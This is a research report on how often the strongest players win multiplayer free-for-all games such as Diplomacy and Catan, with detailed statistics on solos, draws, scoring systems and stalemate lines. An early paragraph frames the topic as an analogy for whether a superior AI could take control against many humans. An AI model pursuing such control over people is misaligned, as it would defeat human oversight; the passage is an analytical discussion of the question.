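# How often the best players win multiplayer strategy games, and whether rivals gang up on the leader

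## How free-for-all games work and what counts as winning

A free-for-all game has three or more players and no fixed teams, so any player may attack or help any other. Two well-known examples are Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and Catan, a board game about settling an island. Strong players face all the others at once, and the others may join forces against them. This report examines how often the best player wins under these conditions.

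The question also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. A common worry is that a system far more intelligent than any human would eventually take control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* objects that allies, money and evident trustworthiness also bring power, and that the smarter party often fails to gain control over the others. Free-for-all games look like a small version of that dispute, with results that can be counted. If the best players win only a modest share of their games, perhaps a superior AI facing many humans would fare no better.

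Counting turns out to be harder than it sounds, mostly because people use the word "win" for several different results. The rules explain why.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They assign the powers at random, which is the only element of chance according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it controls, so centres are both the score and the source of the units needed to capture more. Six powers start with three centres and Russia starts with four, which leaves 12 unclaimed. A player who controls 18 at the end of a Fall turn wins outright.

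Each turn begins with 15 minutes of negotiation, or 30 before the first turn. Players talk privately in twos and threes and can promise one another anything, but no promise is binding, even in writing. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time, so a player who trusted the wrong neighbour finds out too late to respond.

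All units are equally strong, and a province can hold only one. A unit therefore can't dislodge another without support, which a nearby unit provides by giving up its own move to add its strength to the attack. If an army in Marseilles moves into Burgundy with support from an army in Paris, the attack has a strength of two and dislodges an unsupported defender. If the defender also has support from one unit, the strengths are equal and nobody moves. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the supporting unit can belong to a different player, and the player who receives the support cannot refuse it.

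That last provision makes alliances worth having. A player with three units can do little against a neighbour who also has three, but can do much more with help from someone on the neighbour's other side. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) says the game was designed so that no player can win without help from others. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation "almost essential". (In no-press Diplomacy, players send no messages and can signal only through their moves, while press Diplomacy allows them to talk.) But only one player can win outright, so anyone who wants to do so must eventually break with their allies.

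A player needs 18 of the 34 centres to win, which is the smallest possible majority. Once players have claimed every centre, then, until the game ends, the leader's opponents together hold at least as many centres as the leader. This gives them the resources to resist if they unite, but they may not unite, and their units may be in the wrong places. On this map, defenders can sometimes form a stalemate line, a set of positions that they can hold indefinitely.

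### Catan

Catan is a gentler game, a race to ten points. Teuber's *Game Rules & Almanac* describes the standard version for three or four players. The island has 19 hexagonal tiles, and nearly all of them carry a number and produce a resource such as brick or grain. On each turn the active player rolls two dice, and everyone with a settlement beside a tile of that number collects a card. Players spend the cards on roads, settlements (one point each) and cities (two points each). The longest road and the largest army are worth two points each, and the first player to have ten points during their own turn wins.

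A tile numbered 6 produces resources on about 14% of dice rolls and a tile numbered 2 on about 3%, so good placement helps a great deal on average. But a game is short enough that a weaker player can win through lucky rolls.

In Catan, opponents can hold a particular player back mainly by refusing to trade or by using the robber, a piece that blocks one tile. Every trade between players must involve the person whose turn it is. If everyone refuses to trade with the leader, the leader can trade only with the bank, at a default rate of four cards for one. Whoever rolls a 7, the most likely total at 17%, moves the robber to a new tile, which then produces nothing, and steals a random card from an opponent of their choice who has built beside it. Knight cards let a player do the same without rolling a 7. The robber therefore lets each player hurt a chosen rival, but the rival loses only some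 income and a card, whereas in Diplomacy a hostile neighbour can take a player's centres and eventually remove that player from the board.

It is also harder to see who is ahead in Catan than in Diplomacy, where players can count everyone's centres on the map. A few of the cards that Catan players buy are worth a point each, and the owner keeps them secret until they complete the ten points needed to win.

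CATAN's *World Championship Tournament Rules* (2025) treat this kind of politics as part of the game. Players may bargain over where the robber goes, and they may discuss future trades, though nobody has to honour an agreement to trade later. They may also drag out a game to stop someone else from winning if this improves their own position. The rules forbid deliberately giving another player the win with no benefit to oneself. This is the clearest case of kingmaking, in which a player who cannot win decides which of the others does.

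### Solos, draws and board tops

Every championship game of Catan has one clear winner, because play continues until someone reaches ten points. The organisers rank players in the preliminary round by their number of victories. Since each game has one winner, the average player at a table of four wins 25% of the time. This equal share is one divided by the number of players, so someone who wins 35% of four-player games is doing better than average.

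In Diplomacy the equal share is one seventh, or 14.3%, but comparing a player's win rate with it is less simple because a game can end without an outright winner. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* give the object of the game as a "solo victory", which players usually shorten to "solo". This means that one player controls 18 or more of the 34 centres. Any other ending counts here as a draw, whether the survivors agree to stop, the position is blocked or time runs out.

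According to Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, most real-life Diplomacy games end early for lack of time, and practically all modern tournament systems then count centres to decide who did better. The player with the most centres tops the board, whether with a solo or a much smaller position. The Diplomatic Pouch's *C-Diplo*, an article on a tournament scoring system based largely on rank, compares a player who leads with 17 centres to one who leads with 6. The first receives 56 points and the second 45, a small difference for such different positions.

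The official rules of Diplomacy also define winning in more than one way. In the 2008 edition, a game ended either with one player winning by reaching 18 centres or with a shared draw. The 2023 edition adds games with a turn or time limit, in which the player with the most centres at the end is "the winner". A list of tournament winners may therefore include both players who reached 18 centres and players who finished one centre ahead of the next player.

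We can tell very little about a player's skill from their solo rate alone unless we know how often games end in a solo. In seven-player games, the average player solos 14.3% of the time if every game ends in a solo, about 7% (0.5 ÷ 7) if half do, and just under 3% if one in five does. A player who solos in 14% of games is therefore average in the first case, twice as successful as the average in the second, and about five times as successful in the third.

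Comparing a player's solo rate with 14.3%, or one in seven, can be misleading when many games end in draws. Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot, a no-press program, anonymously in 116 games against humans on the website webDiplomacy. It had 16 solos, 43 draws and 57 losses. Its solo rate of 13.8% was slightly below one in seven, but it still won outright more often than its human opponents did. They could have soloed only in the 57 games it lost, and with six opponents per game they filled 696 seats, so they soloed at most 8.2% of the time. SearchBot's solo rate was therefore at least about 1.7 times theirs.

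Gray and colleagues lead with a different number, 26.6%, which is SearchBot's average share of the points in a game, counting draws as well as solo wins. For this measure, 14.3% is the right benchmark, because each game's points add up to one and are divided among seven players. SearchBot scored nearly twice that. It did not win 26.6% of its games, though, because close to half of that figure came from draws.

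Even specialists can confuse outright wins with other measures of success. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy and tested it against a pool of other programs. They reported that it won outright in 22.3% of games, led a draw with the most centres in 29.3%, and had a score share of 23.0%. They defined these three measures separately, but a caption elsewhere in the paper describes equal performance as "a win rate of 1/7", which would be true only if no game ended in a draw.

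### Dividing the points in a draw

A score share depends on how the organisers split a drawn game. Some scoring systems are based on the draw itself, others on centres or on rank. The World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* page lists more than fifty that tournaments have used, two of which matter most for research.

Draw-size scoring depends only on how the game ended. In the basic version, described in the hobby series *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a solo winner takes all the points, the members of a draw split them equally, and losers get nothing. A survivor with one centre earns as much as one with 17. Players therefore have a reason to eliminate weak survivors before agreeing to a draw, since going from a three-way to a two-way draw raises each remaining share from a third to a half.

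Sum-of-squares scoring looks at size. If player *i* has C_i centres at the end, that player's share is

C_i² / ΣC_j²

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the players. Take a game that three survivors agree to draw with 17, 9 and 8 centres. The squares are 289, 81 and 64, which add up to 434.

| Centres at the end | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 33.3% | 66.6% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 18.7% |
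| 8 | 33.3% | 14.7% |

With the same units in the same places, the leader, on 8 centres, has almost exactly the equal share in one column and more than twice the equal share in the other. Squaring also enlarges small differences, so a player with 9 centres has one eighth more than a player with 8 but earns about 27% more points. *Tournament Scoring* approves of the clear results that sum-of-squares gives but says it exaggerates small gaps between powers.

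*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which describes the two systems as webDiplomacy uses them, notes that a player with 18 centres takes the entire pot under either. One more centre for the leader would therefore have made the split 100%, 0% and 0% in both columns. That centre is worth two thirds of the pot to the leader under draw-size scoring and one third under sum-of-squares. For the player on 8 centres, stopping that win is worth 33% of the pot under draw-size scoring and 15% under sum-of-squares, so the choice of scoring system changes players' incentives as well as how their results are recorded.

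Researchers do not always apply the formula the same way. Xu and colleagues state it without an exception for solos, so a solo that ends 18-9-7 earns about 71% of the pot. Their figures fit that reading. The program soloed in 22.3% of games and had a 23.0% score share, so if a solo had earned the whole pot, almost nothing would be left for the many draws in which the program held the most centres. Score shares from two papers may therefore not be directly comparable, even when both call the method sum-of-squares.

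Ratings also try to account for the strength of the opposition. Ghost-Rating, which a webDiplomacy player known as TheGhostmaker developed in 2008, borrows the principle of the Elo system in chess. After each game, a rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the expected one. Ghost-Rating has to calculate expected results for seven players instead of two, and *How exactly does it work?* explains that a player rated 120 should be twice as likely to win as a player rated 60 at the same table. Everyone starts at 100, so someone rated 200 playing six newcomers would expect 200/800, or 25%, of the points. The results used include shares of draws, so a high Ghost-Rating is evidence of a high score share, and a player can earn a high rating with rather few solos.

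## How often Diplomacy games end in an outright win or a draw

About half of the Diplomacy games in the large online collections ended in a solo (an outright win), and most of the rest ended in a draw. The share of solos ranges from about 20% to about 70%, depending on the format, the scoring and the players. Solos appear to be rare at face-to-face tournaments, where many games stop after a few game-years. Because each game has seven players, the average player's solo rate is one seventh of the share of games that end in a solo.

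### Games played by email

In the 1990s many people played Diplomacy by email through "judges", programs that collected the players' orders and worked out the results. Minshall's Diplomacy Skill Index, a rating report from the mid-1990s, lists how 413 standard games and 135 no-press games ended. In the standard games, players knew who their opponents were and could write to them privately.

| Result | Standard games | No-press games |
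|---|---|---|
| Solo | 175 (42.4%) | 94 (69.6%) |
| Two-way draw | 54 (13.1%) | 7 (5.2%) |
| Three-way draw | 121 (29.3%) | 27 (20.0%) |
| Four-way draw | 39 (9.4%) | 6 (4.4%) |
| Five-way draw | 18 (4.4%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Six-way draw | 5 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Seven-way draw | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |

Three-way draws were more than twice as common as two-way draws. Self, in *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* (1995), attributes the same pattern to greed, since a two-way draw requires each player to stop at 17 centres, one short of a win. Self counted 635 email games in all formats and found that almost exactly half ended in solos. This count doesn't independently confirm the Skill Index, because both drew on the Hall of Fame, an archive of email results.

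*The Endgame in Diplomacy* (Nelson, 1996) gives a somewhat lower figure, based on a database of 260 internet games. A single player won 105 of them (40%), 39 ended in a two-way draw (15%) and 68 in a three-way draw (26%). The remaining 48 were presumably larger draws. But 14 of the 105 wins were concessions, in which the opponents gave up before the leader had 18 centres. Ten of those 14 leaders had 16 or 17 centres, so most would probably have reached 18 anyway. Without the concessions, the win rate is 35%.

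The largest of these collections is in Burton's *The Statistician* (2007), an article in the Diplomatic Pouch. It covers 10,953 games on the standard map, excluding those with unusual rules that might upset the balance. Overall, 52.1% ended in a solo. The rate was 46.7% in the 5,492 games with full press and 58.8% in the 4,878 without press, which is what we'd expect if talking helps players organise against a leader. The other 583 games restricted communication in some way, and their solo rate was also 46.7%. Because the overall figure depends on the share of no-press games in the collection, the full-press rate is a better guide to ordinary Diplomacy.

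Players who quit are a problem for all of these counts. Hunter's *Solo Percentages* (2003) gives results for full-press email games by player instead of by game, and 5.27% of the entries are wins. In games that ended in a solo, 12.41% of the entries are wins, compared with the 14.29% expected from seven players. That works out at about eight entries per game, and the extra one is presumably a replacement for someone who dropped out. Dividing 5.27 by 12.41 therefore gives a better estimate of the solo rate, about 42%, than multiplying 5.27% by seven, which gives 37%. Excluding the roughly 7% of games that stopped before they had a result raises the estimate to about 46%, very close to Burton's full-press figure.

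Players also seem to have quit often in the games Minshall reports on. The average power earned 1.22 points per standard game but the average person earned only 0.82, a gap Minshall attributes to dropouts, who score nothing. An abandoned power is easy for its neighbours to conquer, so quitting probably produces some solo wins that wouldn't otherwise happen, though it's hard to tell how many.

### Games played on websites

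Most of the recent evidence comes from websites, above all webDiplomacy. With help from the webDiplomacy team, Paquette, Lu and colleagues assembled 156,468 human games to train a program called DipNet, which they describe in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). In their table of outcomes, 39.9% of games ended in a win and 60.1% in a draw. The seven powers' win rates in the same table add up to only 37.7%, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.

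Draws in this dataset included about 4.5 players on average, based on how often each power took part in one, compared with 3.2 in the Skill Index's standard games. Many of these games may have ended by agreement before they were fully played out. The table also combines all press types. In the dataset, 105,266 games allowed private messages and 33,279 allowed no messages at all.

A 2021 webDiplomacy forum thread, *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*, gives a very different number. One contributor had collected 37,831 ranked games from the site, and the seven powers' win rates add up to 59%. Another contributor found this hard to reconcile with experience, and others replied that most online games involve beginners or people who aren't very committed.

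The site's scoring explains much of the difference. For years webDiplomacy offered "points per supply centre", which gave players points for the centres they held even if somebody else won. A player in a strong second place therefore had little reason to stop the leader, unlike a player under draw-size scoring. In December 2020 a contributor to another thread, *How often do games draw?*, counted solos under each system. They looked separately at games in which each player had staked more than 100 of the site's points, as a rough way to identify experienced players.

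| Scoring and stake | Solos in games with messages | Solos in no-press games |
|---|---|---|
| Points per centre, all games | 63.5% | 69% |
| Points per centre, high stakes | 60.6% | 75% |
| Draw-size, all games | 42.2% | 44% |
| Draw-size, high stakes | 20.3% | 32% |

Some of these samples are small. The 20.3% comes from 281 games and the 75% from 67. In the 2021 thread, 295 high-stakes games with draw-size scoring had a solo rate of about 24%, but many of them are probably the same games.

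Even so, in the table's games with messages, high stakes go with half as many solos under draw-size scoring but almost no difference under points per centre. This suggests that experienced players stop the leader mostly when the scoring rewards them for it, since better defence alone should have made solos rarer under both systems. Scoring doesn't explain everything, because the solo rate in points-per-centre games with messages fell from around 70% in the older half to around 50% in the newer half under the same rules for dividing points.

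*Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (nopunin10did, 2019) includes a statistical analysis of 179 full-press games on PlayDiplomacy, where rated games also used draw-size scoring. The output implies that almost exactly half ended in solo wins. That is higher than webDiplomacy's 42.2%, but with so few games the difference could be due to chance.

The old email figures match later ones for ordinary games with private messages, but not for no-press games. Solos made up 42.4% of ordinary games in the Skill Index and 42.2% on webDiplomacy a quarter of a century later, with draws split equally in both cases. In no-press games, solos made up 69.6% in the Skill Index and 58.8% in Burton's larger collection, but only 44% on webDiplomacy under draw-size scoring, so most of the old gap between press and no-press games has gone. The email averages are also a poor guide to games among committed players,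 only about a fifth of which ended in a solo under draw-size scoring.

### The main stalemate line

Committed players can stop solos so often because the map makes it easier. The main stalemate line, as experienced players call it, divides the 34 centres into two groups of 17. According to Burton, the north-western group consists of the nine home centres of England, France and Germany, the seven neutral centres in Iberia, the Low Countries and Scandinavia, and St Petersburg. The south-eastern group contains the home centres of Austria, Italy and Turkey, Russia's other three home centres, the four Balkan centres and Tunis.

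Suppose France has conquered the whole north-west. It has 17 centres and can keep 17 units, as many as all its surviving opponents put together. It needs one more centre to win, and that centre has to be on the other side of the stalemate line.

This last step is much harder than it looks, because only a unit that could itself move into a province can support an attack on it, so France can use just a few of its units at any one point. The defenders need only enough units in the right places to match the strongest attack France can make on each threatened province, since an attack fails when the two sides are equally strong. Once those units are in place, the defenders can repeat the same orders every turn and France can't make progress. The line also holds against attacks from the other side, so a Turkey that holds the entire south-east can get stuck on 17 just as easily.

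A leader therefore has to take centres on the far side before the defenders close the line. Burton mapped which centres each power held in the year it won, and in most solos the winner held mostly centres on one side and a few across the line. France's solos included St Petersburg almost twice as often as Venice, even though St Petersburg is at least four turns from any French home centre and Venice is two turns from Marseilles, so distance alone doesn't explain which centres winners held. Russia is the exception because it starts with centres on both sides. Its solos came a year or two sooner than those of the other powers, and only 5% of them didn't include St Petersburg.

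The line also affects which rivals a winner has to eliminate. England won outright in 7.0% of all the games Burton analysed, but in only 3.0% of those in which Germany survived. Germany's home centres are among the 17 that England usually needs. When Austria survived, England's rate rose to 11.0%. Burton attributes this increase to a spoiler effect, in which an active power on the far side of the line keeps others too busy to stop the leader.

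Several players usually have to hold the line together to stop a leader from winning. Calhamer, who designed Diplomacy, seems to have had opponents who don't work together in mind when he set the winning total at 18 centres. In a passage that RoganJosh (2021) quotes in the webDiplomacy thread about draws, Calhamer explains the rule by imagining 18 units against "a disunited combination of only 16 units". Opponents who unite while the leader still has 17 centres or fewer can stop the leader from taking an 18th.

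Whether the other players can stop a solo win depends partly on experience. According to one contributor to that thread, experienced players know how to form stalemate lines and can see a solo coming well in advance, so winning is nearly impossible unless somebody throws the game. A beginner may not notice the danger until the leader has crossed the line. Even a finished line can fail if the defenders turn on each other. RoganJosh argues that players who can't win should accept a draw shared among more players, since trying to eliminate a weak partner may let the leader through.

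Draws are especially common once few players are left. Nelson estimated that when a game gets down to three players, it ends in a solo about 25% of the time, a two-way draw 27% and a three-way draw 48%. This estimate assumes that every survivor shares in a draw and that any game with two survivors earlier had three. It also relies on who was left at the end of each game, which may differ from the position a year or two before. Still, it fits a common endgame, in which two of the three remaining players have strong reason to stop the leader from winning.

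### Tournament time limits

Email games had no set end and could run until someone won or the players agreed to a draw, but tournament games usually have a limit. Birsan's *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide* (2004, revised 2025) describes events that end every game in a set game-year, most commonly 1907, 1909 or 1911, and others that stop play after a certain number of hours. A few let games run to a natural finish, but this is going out of favour. Norman reports in *Scoring Draws* never having played a tournament game without a time limit before World DipCon 8 in 1998.

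These deadlines come earlier than a typical solo. Diplomacy begins in 1901, and the median full-press solo in Burton's collection took 11 game-years, so it came in 1911. Self found that solos came on average between 1911 and 1912 for most powers, about a year earlier for Austria and about two years earlier for Russia. A tournament that stops in 1907 would have cut off most of those email games before anyone reached 18 centers.

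We can't apply the email timings directly to tournaments, though, because players behave differently when they know the end is near. Birsan reports that short deadlines lead to fighting in the first year, more risk-taking and faster changes of alliance. Players also become much more cutthroat in the last two game-years. That should make some solos happen earlier, although a player who attacks an ally in the final year may only want one or two more centres.

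Many boards end before the deadline. In the *How often do games draw?* thread, one player listed the final years of nine boards at Carnage 2019, a face-to-face tournament. One ended in 1903, two in 1904, one in 1905, three in 1906 and two in 1907. Early votes for a draw were a major reason. On one board, this player was sharing the lead and cast the only vote against a draw in 1904. At the online version of the event in 2020, 18 boards ended between 1904 and 1910, and all five in the second round ended in 1907, perhaps because of a time limit.

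Players also agree to draws early outside tournaments. The median full-press game lasted 11 game-years whether or not it ended in a solo. Burton had expected draws to take longer, since a leader often keeps trying for years after the defenders have formed a line that can't be broken. Burton attributes the result to players agreeing to some draws long before they have to. Such draws are poor evidence that the defenders could have stopped the leader, because the game ended before that was tested.

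An article in Diplomacy World describes rules at some tournaments that let organisers declare a draw without the players' agreement when time runs out, for example in favour of an alliance with more than 20 centres. The article objects that the alliance might not have held if the game had continued.

It is uncertain how much all this lowers the solo rate at face-to-face tournaments. In *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995*, Agar expected three kinds of result at the event: rare outright victories, more common agreed draws, and games that reached the final year unresolved. This is an organiser's judgement rather than a count, but he had to choose a scoring system based on it.

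The World Diplomacy Database's *Variants' statistics* offer some indirect support. The database covers 11,381 boards since 1975, 9,974 from tournaments and 1,407 from leagues. On the 100 boards from 2019, players eliminated 164 powers, or 1.6 per board, half the average of 3.2 in the Skill Index's standard email games. The World Diplomacy Database average has been below 2.4 in every year since 1975. Solos usually come after several eliminations (at least three in 82 of Nelson's 105 wins), so the low averages are consistent with games ending while most players are still alive. However, the elimination counts don't show how many of those boards ended in a solo.

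Maletsky notes in Diplomacy World (2020) that if tournaments scored only solos, the overwhelming majority of players would finish tied. This is weak evidence that tournament solos are rare, because it would be true even if half of all games ended in one. The average player would then win one game in 14, and after three rounds about 80% of the field would still have no solo.

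## How often the strongest human Diplomacy players win

Strong players probably solo (win outright) in 10% to 25% of their competitive games, compared with an average of about 4%. Leading tournament players top the board, which only requires finishing with the most supply centers, in roughly 35% to 50% of their games. Most of these records cover too few games to give precise rates, and players disagree about whether solo rates are low because solos are hard or because good players don't try for them.

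### Board tops at tournaments

Gwen Maggi, the world champion of 2010 and 2019, has by far the longest record among the 25 leading players listed in the World Diplomacy Database. The seven players below show the range of the list, which ranks players by the last column.

| Player | Boards | "Victories" | "Topping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Schroder Amundsen | 10 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Denis Serrano | 45 | 51.1% | 48.5% |
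| Tanya Gill | 31 | 54.8% | 43.5% |
| Samy Malki | 101 | 47.5% | 42.1% |
| Xavier Blanchot | 108 | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Sid-Ahmed Sedjai | 78 | 46.2% | 39.5% |
| Gwen Maggi | 334 | 41.3% | 35.5% |

The list doesn't define either term, but "victories" can't mean solos. A player who solos always has the most centres, so if victories were solos, each player's topping rate would be at least as high as their victory rate. For all 25 players, the topping rate is the same as the victory rate or lower.

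"Victories" seems to count every board top in full, while "topping" divides a shared top among the players who tied. Amundsen has six victories in ten boards but a topping rate of 52.5%, or 5.25 boards. That is possible only if Amundsen finished alone in first place five times and shared first place with three others once.

The topping column is the better one to compare with the equal share of 14.3%, because the fractions on each board add up to one. Maggi's topping rate of 35.5% is about two and a half times the equal share. The average victory rate must be a little above 14.3%, because a tie counts as a victory for each tied player. It would be about 17% if ties were as common for everyone as they are for Maggi.

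Neither column gives a solo rate, but they show that Maggi soloed on at most 35.5% of those 334 boards. The true rate is probably much lower, because many tournament games stop before anyone is likely to have 18 centres.

Maggi is the only world champion among the 25. Andrew Goff and Cyrille Sevin have each won the title three times, but if the list is complete, neither tops the board in more than 35.5% of games. This is probably partly because champions meet stronger opponents. Most of the players above Maggi also have short records, which tend to produce extreme percentages.

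### Short records and lucky ones

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a record can tell us. It is a range calculated so that, over many such records, about 95% of the ranges would include the player's true rate. For a player who wins a fraction *p* of *n* games, one standard version (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Amundsen won 6 of 10 boards, which suggests an underlying win rate between 31% and 83%. Maggi won 138 of 334, which suggests one between 36% and 47%. Ten games are too few to tell whether Amundsen is much better than Maggi or somewhat worse. The calculation treats games as independent, but they aren't quite, because the same opponents meet repeatedly. The true ranges are therefore probably a bit wider.

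The interval for a player at the top of a ranking is also misleading, because sorting hundreds of records by victory rate brings the lucky ones to the top. A player whose true rate is 30% has about a 1 in 21 chance of winning six or more boards out of ten, so we'd expect one in a couple of dozen such players to do it. Even an average player, at 17%, would do it about once in 370 attempts.

The Diplomacy Skill Index rated email players in the 1990s. Its top twenty players in standard games had completed or abandoned 112 games between them and won 35 of those solo. That is 31%, compared with an average of 6% for standard games. Seventeen of the twenty had played between two and eight games each.

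Minshall, who compiled the index, knew about the problem and reduced the rating of anyone with fewer than six completed games. Jorge Llambias had won both of his games, worth 7 points each before adjustments, but his rating was only 2.56. That still placed him eighth. Twelve of the top twenty had fewer than six games.

The index also covers anonymous games, in which players could write to one another privately but didn't know who their opponents were. These games didn't count towards the standard list, so we can use them to check how much of the success of that list's top ten players was luck. All ten also appear in a combined list of standard and anonymous games, so subtracting their standard records from their combined records gives their results in anonymous games alone.

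| | Games | Solos | Solo rate | Average solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, standard games | 53 | 24 | 45% | 6.1% |
| Same ten, anonymous games | 28 | 5 | 18% | 6.5% |

Their solo rate fell by more than half in the games that weren't used to select them. Alan Bick, who ranked first with five solos in eight standard games, had one solo in seven anonymous games. The group's 18% was still nearly three times the average, so they seem to have been good as well as lucky. The sample is small (the interval runs from 8% to 36%), and they dropped out of seven of the 28 games, which lowers their rate. They also couldn't benefit from their reputations, though a reputation for winning might have been a disadvantage.

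Minshall won nine of 18 no-press games solo, one of the more convincing records in the index. The interval for the true solo rate is 29% to 71%, well above the no-press average of about 10%. But this is the best record among 438 players, so the true rate is more likely to be in the lower part of that range.

A weak field can improve a player's record as much as luck can. *Bill Hackenbracht wins GUD Con 2020* (Zhang, 2020) describes a tournament with 24 players, most fairly new to Diplomacy and some who had never played. Hackenbracht won, and the best result was a 17-centre Turkey. A database that records only board tops would count that result the same as a board top at a world championship.

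Records on websites vary in the same way. A webDiplomacy player called dangerford ranks only 4,957th in the site's overall Ghost-Rating but has soloed in 8 of 52 press games on the standard map, or 15%. Four opponents abandoned one of the games dangerford won, though two of them had no centres left by then. webDiplomacy lists 63 wins for another player, Rait, or 48% of Rait's games, yet Rait's full-press rating is 98, just below the starting rating of 100. The 48% may combine several kinds of game, so it can't be read as a solo rate in ordinary Diplomacy.

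### Solo rates of highly rated players

The clearest estimate for serious players comes from *Winning Diplomacy*, a strategy guide by James (2021). James estimates that about 30% of competitive online games with messages end in a solo, so an average player solos in just over 4% of them. Competitive players can reach 10% to 15%, and "the most dangerous may see 25% or better". The 30% comes from what James calls an ad-hoc survey, and the figures for individual players are also estimates. If they are right, a good player solos two to three and a half times as often as the average player, and the very best nearly six times as often.

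The 2019 Online Diplomacy Championship was an international event played on webDiplomacy, with two preliminary rounds and a seven-player final. *ODC 2019 Tournament Start* (webDiplomacy, 2020) gives the seven finalists' overall record in full-press games on the site, as calculated by one of them. They had won solo in 17.6% of those games, drawn 59.9% and been eliminated in 22.5%. One of the seven had never won solo.

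The average player solos in about 6% of webDiplomacy games with messages and draw-size scoring, so the finalists soloed roughly three times as often. Among players who staked more than 100 points, the average is about 3%, so the finalists' rate would be six times as high. Both comparisons are inexact because some of the finalists' games probably used other scoring systems.

These figures allow a rough test of a contributor's complaint, in webDiplomacy's *All Diplomacy Scoring Stinks* in late 2020, that players with "10% win rates" were at the top of the full-press Ghost-Rating. The finalists are a reasonable group to check because they ranked 2, 3, 13, 18, 51, 57 and 60 in that rating in January 2020, according to webDiplomacy's *2019 ODC Finals (retrospective)* (2020).

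A 10% solo rate is believable for some top players, since one person in the top 60 had a solo rate of zero, but it is probably too low for top players in general. It is still better than the contributor implied, because it is more than twice the average in James's figures.

The 17.6% may itself be too high, for the reasons that apply to the email players. Several finalists were new to the site and can't have played many games there. Two entered the rating only in June 2019, at 434th and 692nd. The championship did much to raise their ranks, so their records include some of the games that made them finalists. One of them, teccles, had started playing Diplomacy in March 2019 and put the result down partly to "more than my share of luck".

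In most of these games, the finalists also faced weaker opponents than they would in the final. The seven finalists could not average a 17.6% solo rate against each other, because only one player can solo each game. Seven equally good players would average at most 14.3% each.

The championship's earlier rounds suggest that solos become rarer as the field gets stronger. Players soloed in 12 of 37 first-round games (32%) but in only one of the eight semi-finals. This could easily be chance, since a 32% solo rate would still produce one solo or none in eight games about one time in five.

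Solo counts for face-to-face champions are harder to find. At the 2018 world championship, two-time champion Doug Moore finished second with scores of 74.9, 67.5, 0, 100 and 0, according to webDiplomacy's *2018 World Diplomacy Championships* (2018). The 100 looks like a solo, and the zeros could be eliminations or rounds that Moore didn't play. That would be one solo in three to five games, which is too small a sample to estimate a rate.

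Other players have won tournaments without a solo victory. *The Champion's Corner* (2020), a series of interviews with tournament winners, includes one who took first place thanks to a shared board top. It also includes Jeff Hayman, who soloed three times in one online tournament, a feat the series calls "legendary".

### Ability or aims

Players have long argued about what a low rate of solo wins means. Diplomacy World published David Cohen's essay *The Soloist Manifesto* in 2004. A low rate shows the limits of skill if strong players rarely solo because their opponents can stop them, but it is partly a choice if they rarely solo because they settle for draws.

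James takes the second view. He says typical experienced players hope from the start to find an ally, eliminate a neighbour and agree a three- or four-way draw in about 1908. They give up their chances of a solo win to stop anyone else getting one. New players take more risks, so somebody often wins. James thinks a player who wants solos should take those risks too, and accept losing more games.

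The contributor who complained about 10% win rates made this argument more precisely, saying that a move is right if it raises your chance of winning by just 1 percentage point, even if it raises another player's chance by 5 or 10 points.

Whether that is correct depends entirely on what a draw is worth. Suppose a player can expect an *n*-way draw worth 1/*n* of the points, and is considering a move that adds *a* to their own chance of a solo and *b* to the chance that someone else solos. The move gains *a* but gives up a draw in a further *a* + *b* of cases, so the average change in the player's score is

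a − (a + b)/n

This is positive only if *b* is less than (*n* − 1) times *a*. If the likely alternative is a four-way draw, one extra point of winning chance is worth at most three extra points of risk. The limit is two points for a three-way draw and one for a two-way draw. Draw-size scoring therefore rewards caution. In all three cases, accepting 5 or 10 extra points of risk for one point of winning chance is a mistake, although it would be right if only solos counted.

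That doesn't prove the scoring makes them cautious. One highly rated player replied in the same thread that experienced players have their own objectives and tolerance for risk, which the scoring barely affects. The player cited a recent game in which top-rated players didn't bother to eliminate two weaker players, even though a three-way draw would have been fairly easy to arrange and would have earned the survivors more rating points. Another contributor recalled a long campaign to make winner-takes-all scoring the site's default. Supporters expected it to change how people played, but the contributor said it didn't.

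The 2019 championship used sum-of-squares scoring, which rewards extra centres in a draw. Players described some entrants adapting to this and others not. In webDiplomacy's *ODC 2019 Tournament Discussion (finished games only)* (2019), Octavious, who won the event in 2015, reported having once tried to play for the scoring system and done worse as a result. Another entrant noticed people eliminating small powers as if draw-size scoring applied. In the endgame, teccles fought for single centres because of the scoring, while one of the other two players in the draw still played as if it were draw-size and the other just wanted the game to end.

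High-stakes webDiplomacy games with messages ended in a solo about three times as often under points-per-centre scoring as under draw-size scoring. This is still the strongest evidence that scoring matters. Players choose which games to join, and cautious players may prefer draw-size scoring, which could explain part of the difference. But a difference this large would be unlikely if scoring didn't affect experienced players.

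The format of a tournament can matter even more than how each game is scored. Brumark, who went on to win the 2019 championship, turned down a solo as England at the end of a first-round game. France had passed up a similar chance earlier. The two shared a draw worth 50 points each, which Brumark knew was enough to reach the next round. Brumark said the decision would almost certainly have been different in a one-off game or earlier in the tournament. Another finalist would have taken the solo "on principle" and pointed out that solos served as tiebreakers.

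So the eventual champion's record shows a draw in a game that the player could have won solo. Players can also settle for a lead. In webDiplomacy's *ODC 2019 Tournament Start*, a player in the final, which was set to end in 1925, explained that they attacked France in 1920 only to gain enough to stay ahead until then. If the game had been longer, this player would probably have kept the alliance.

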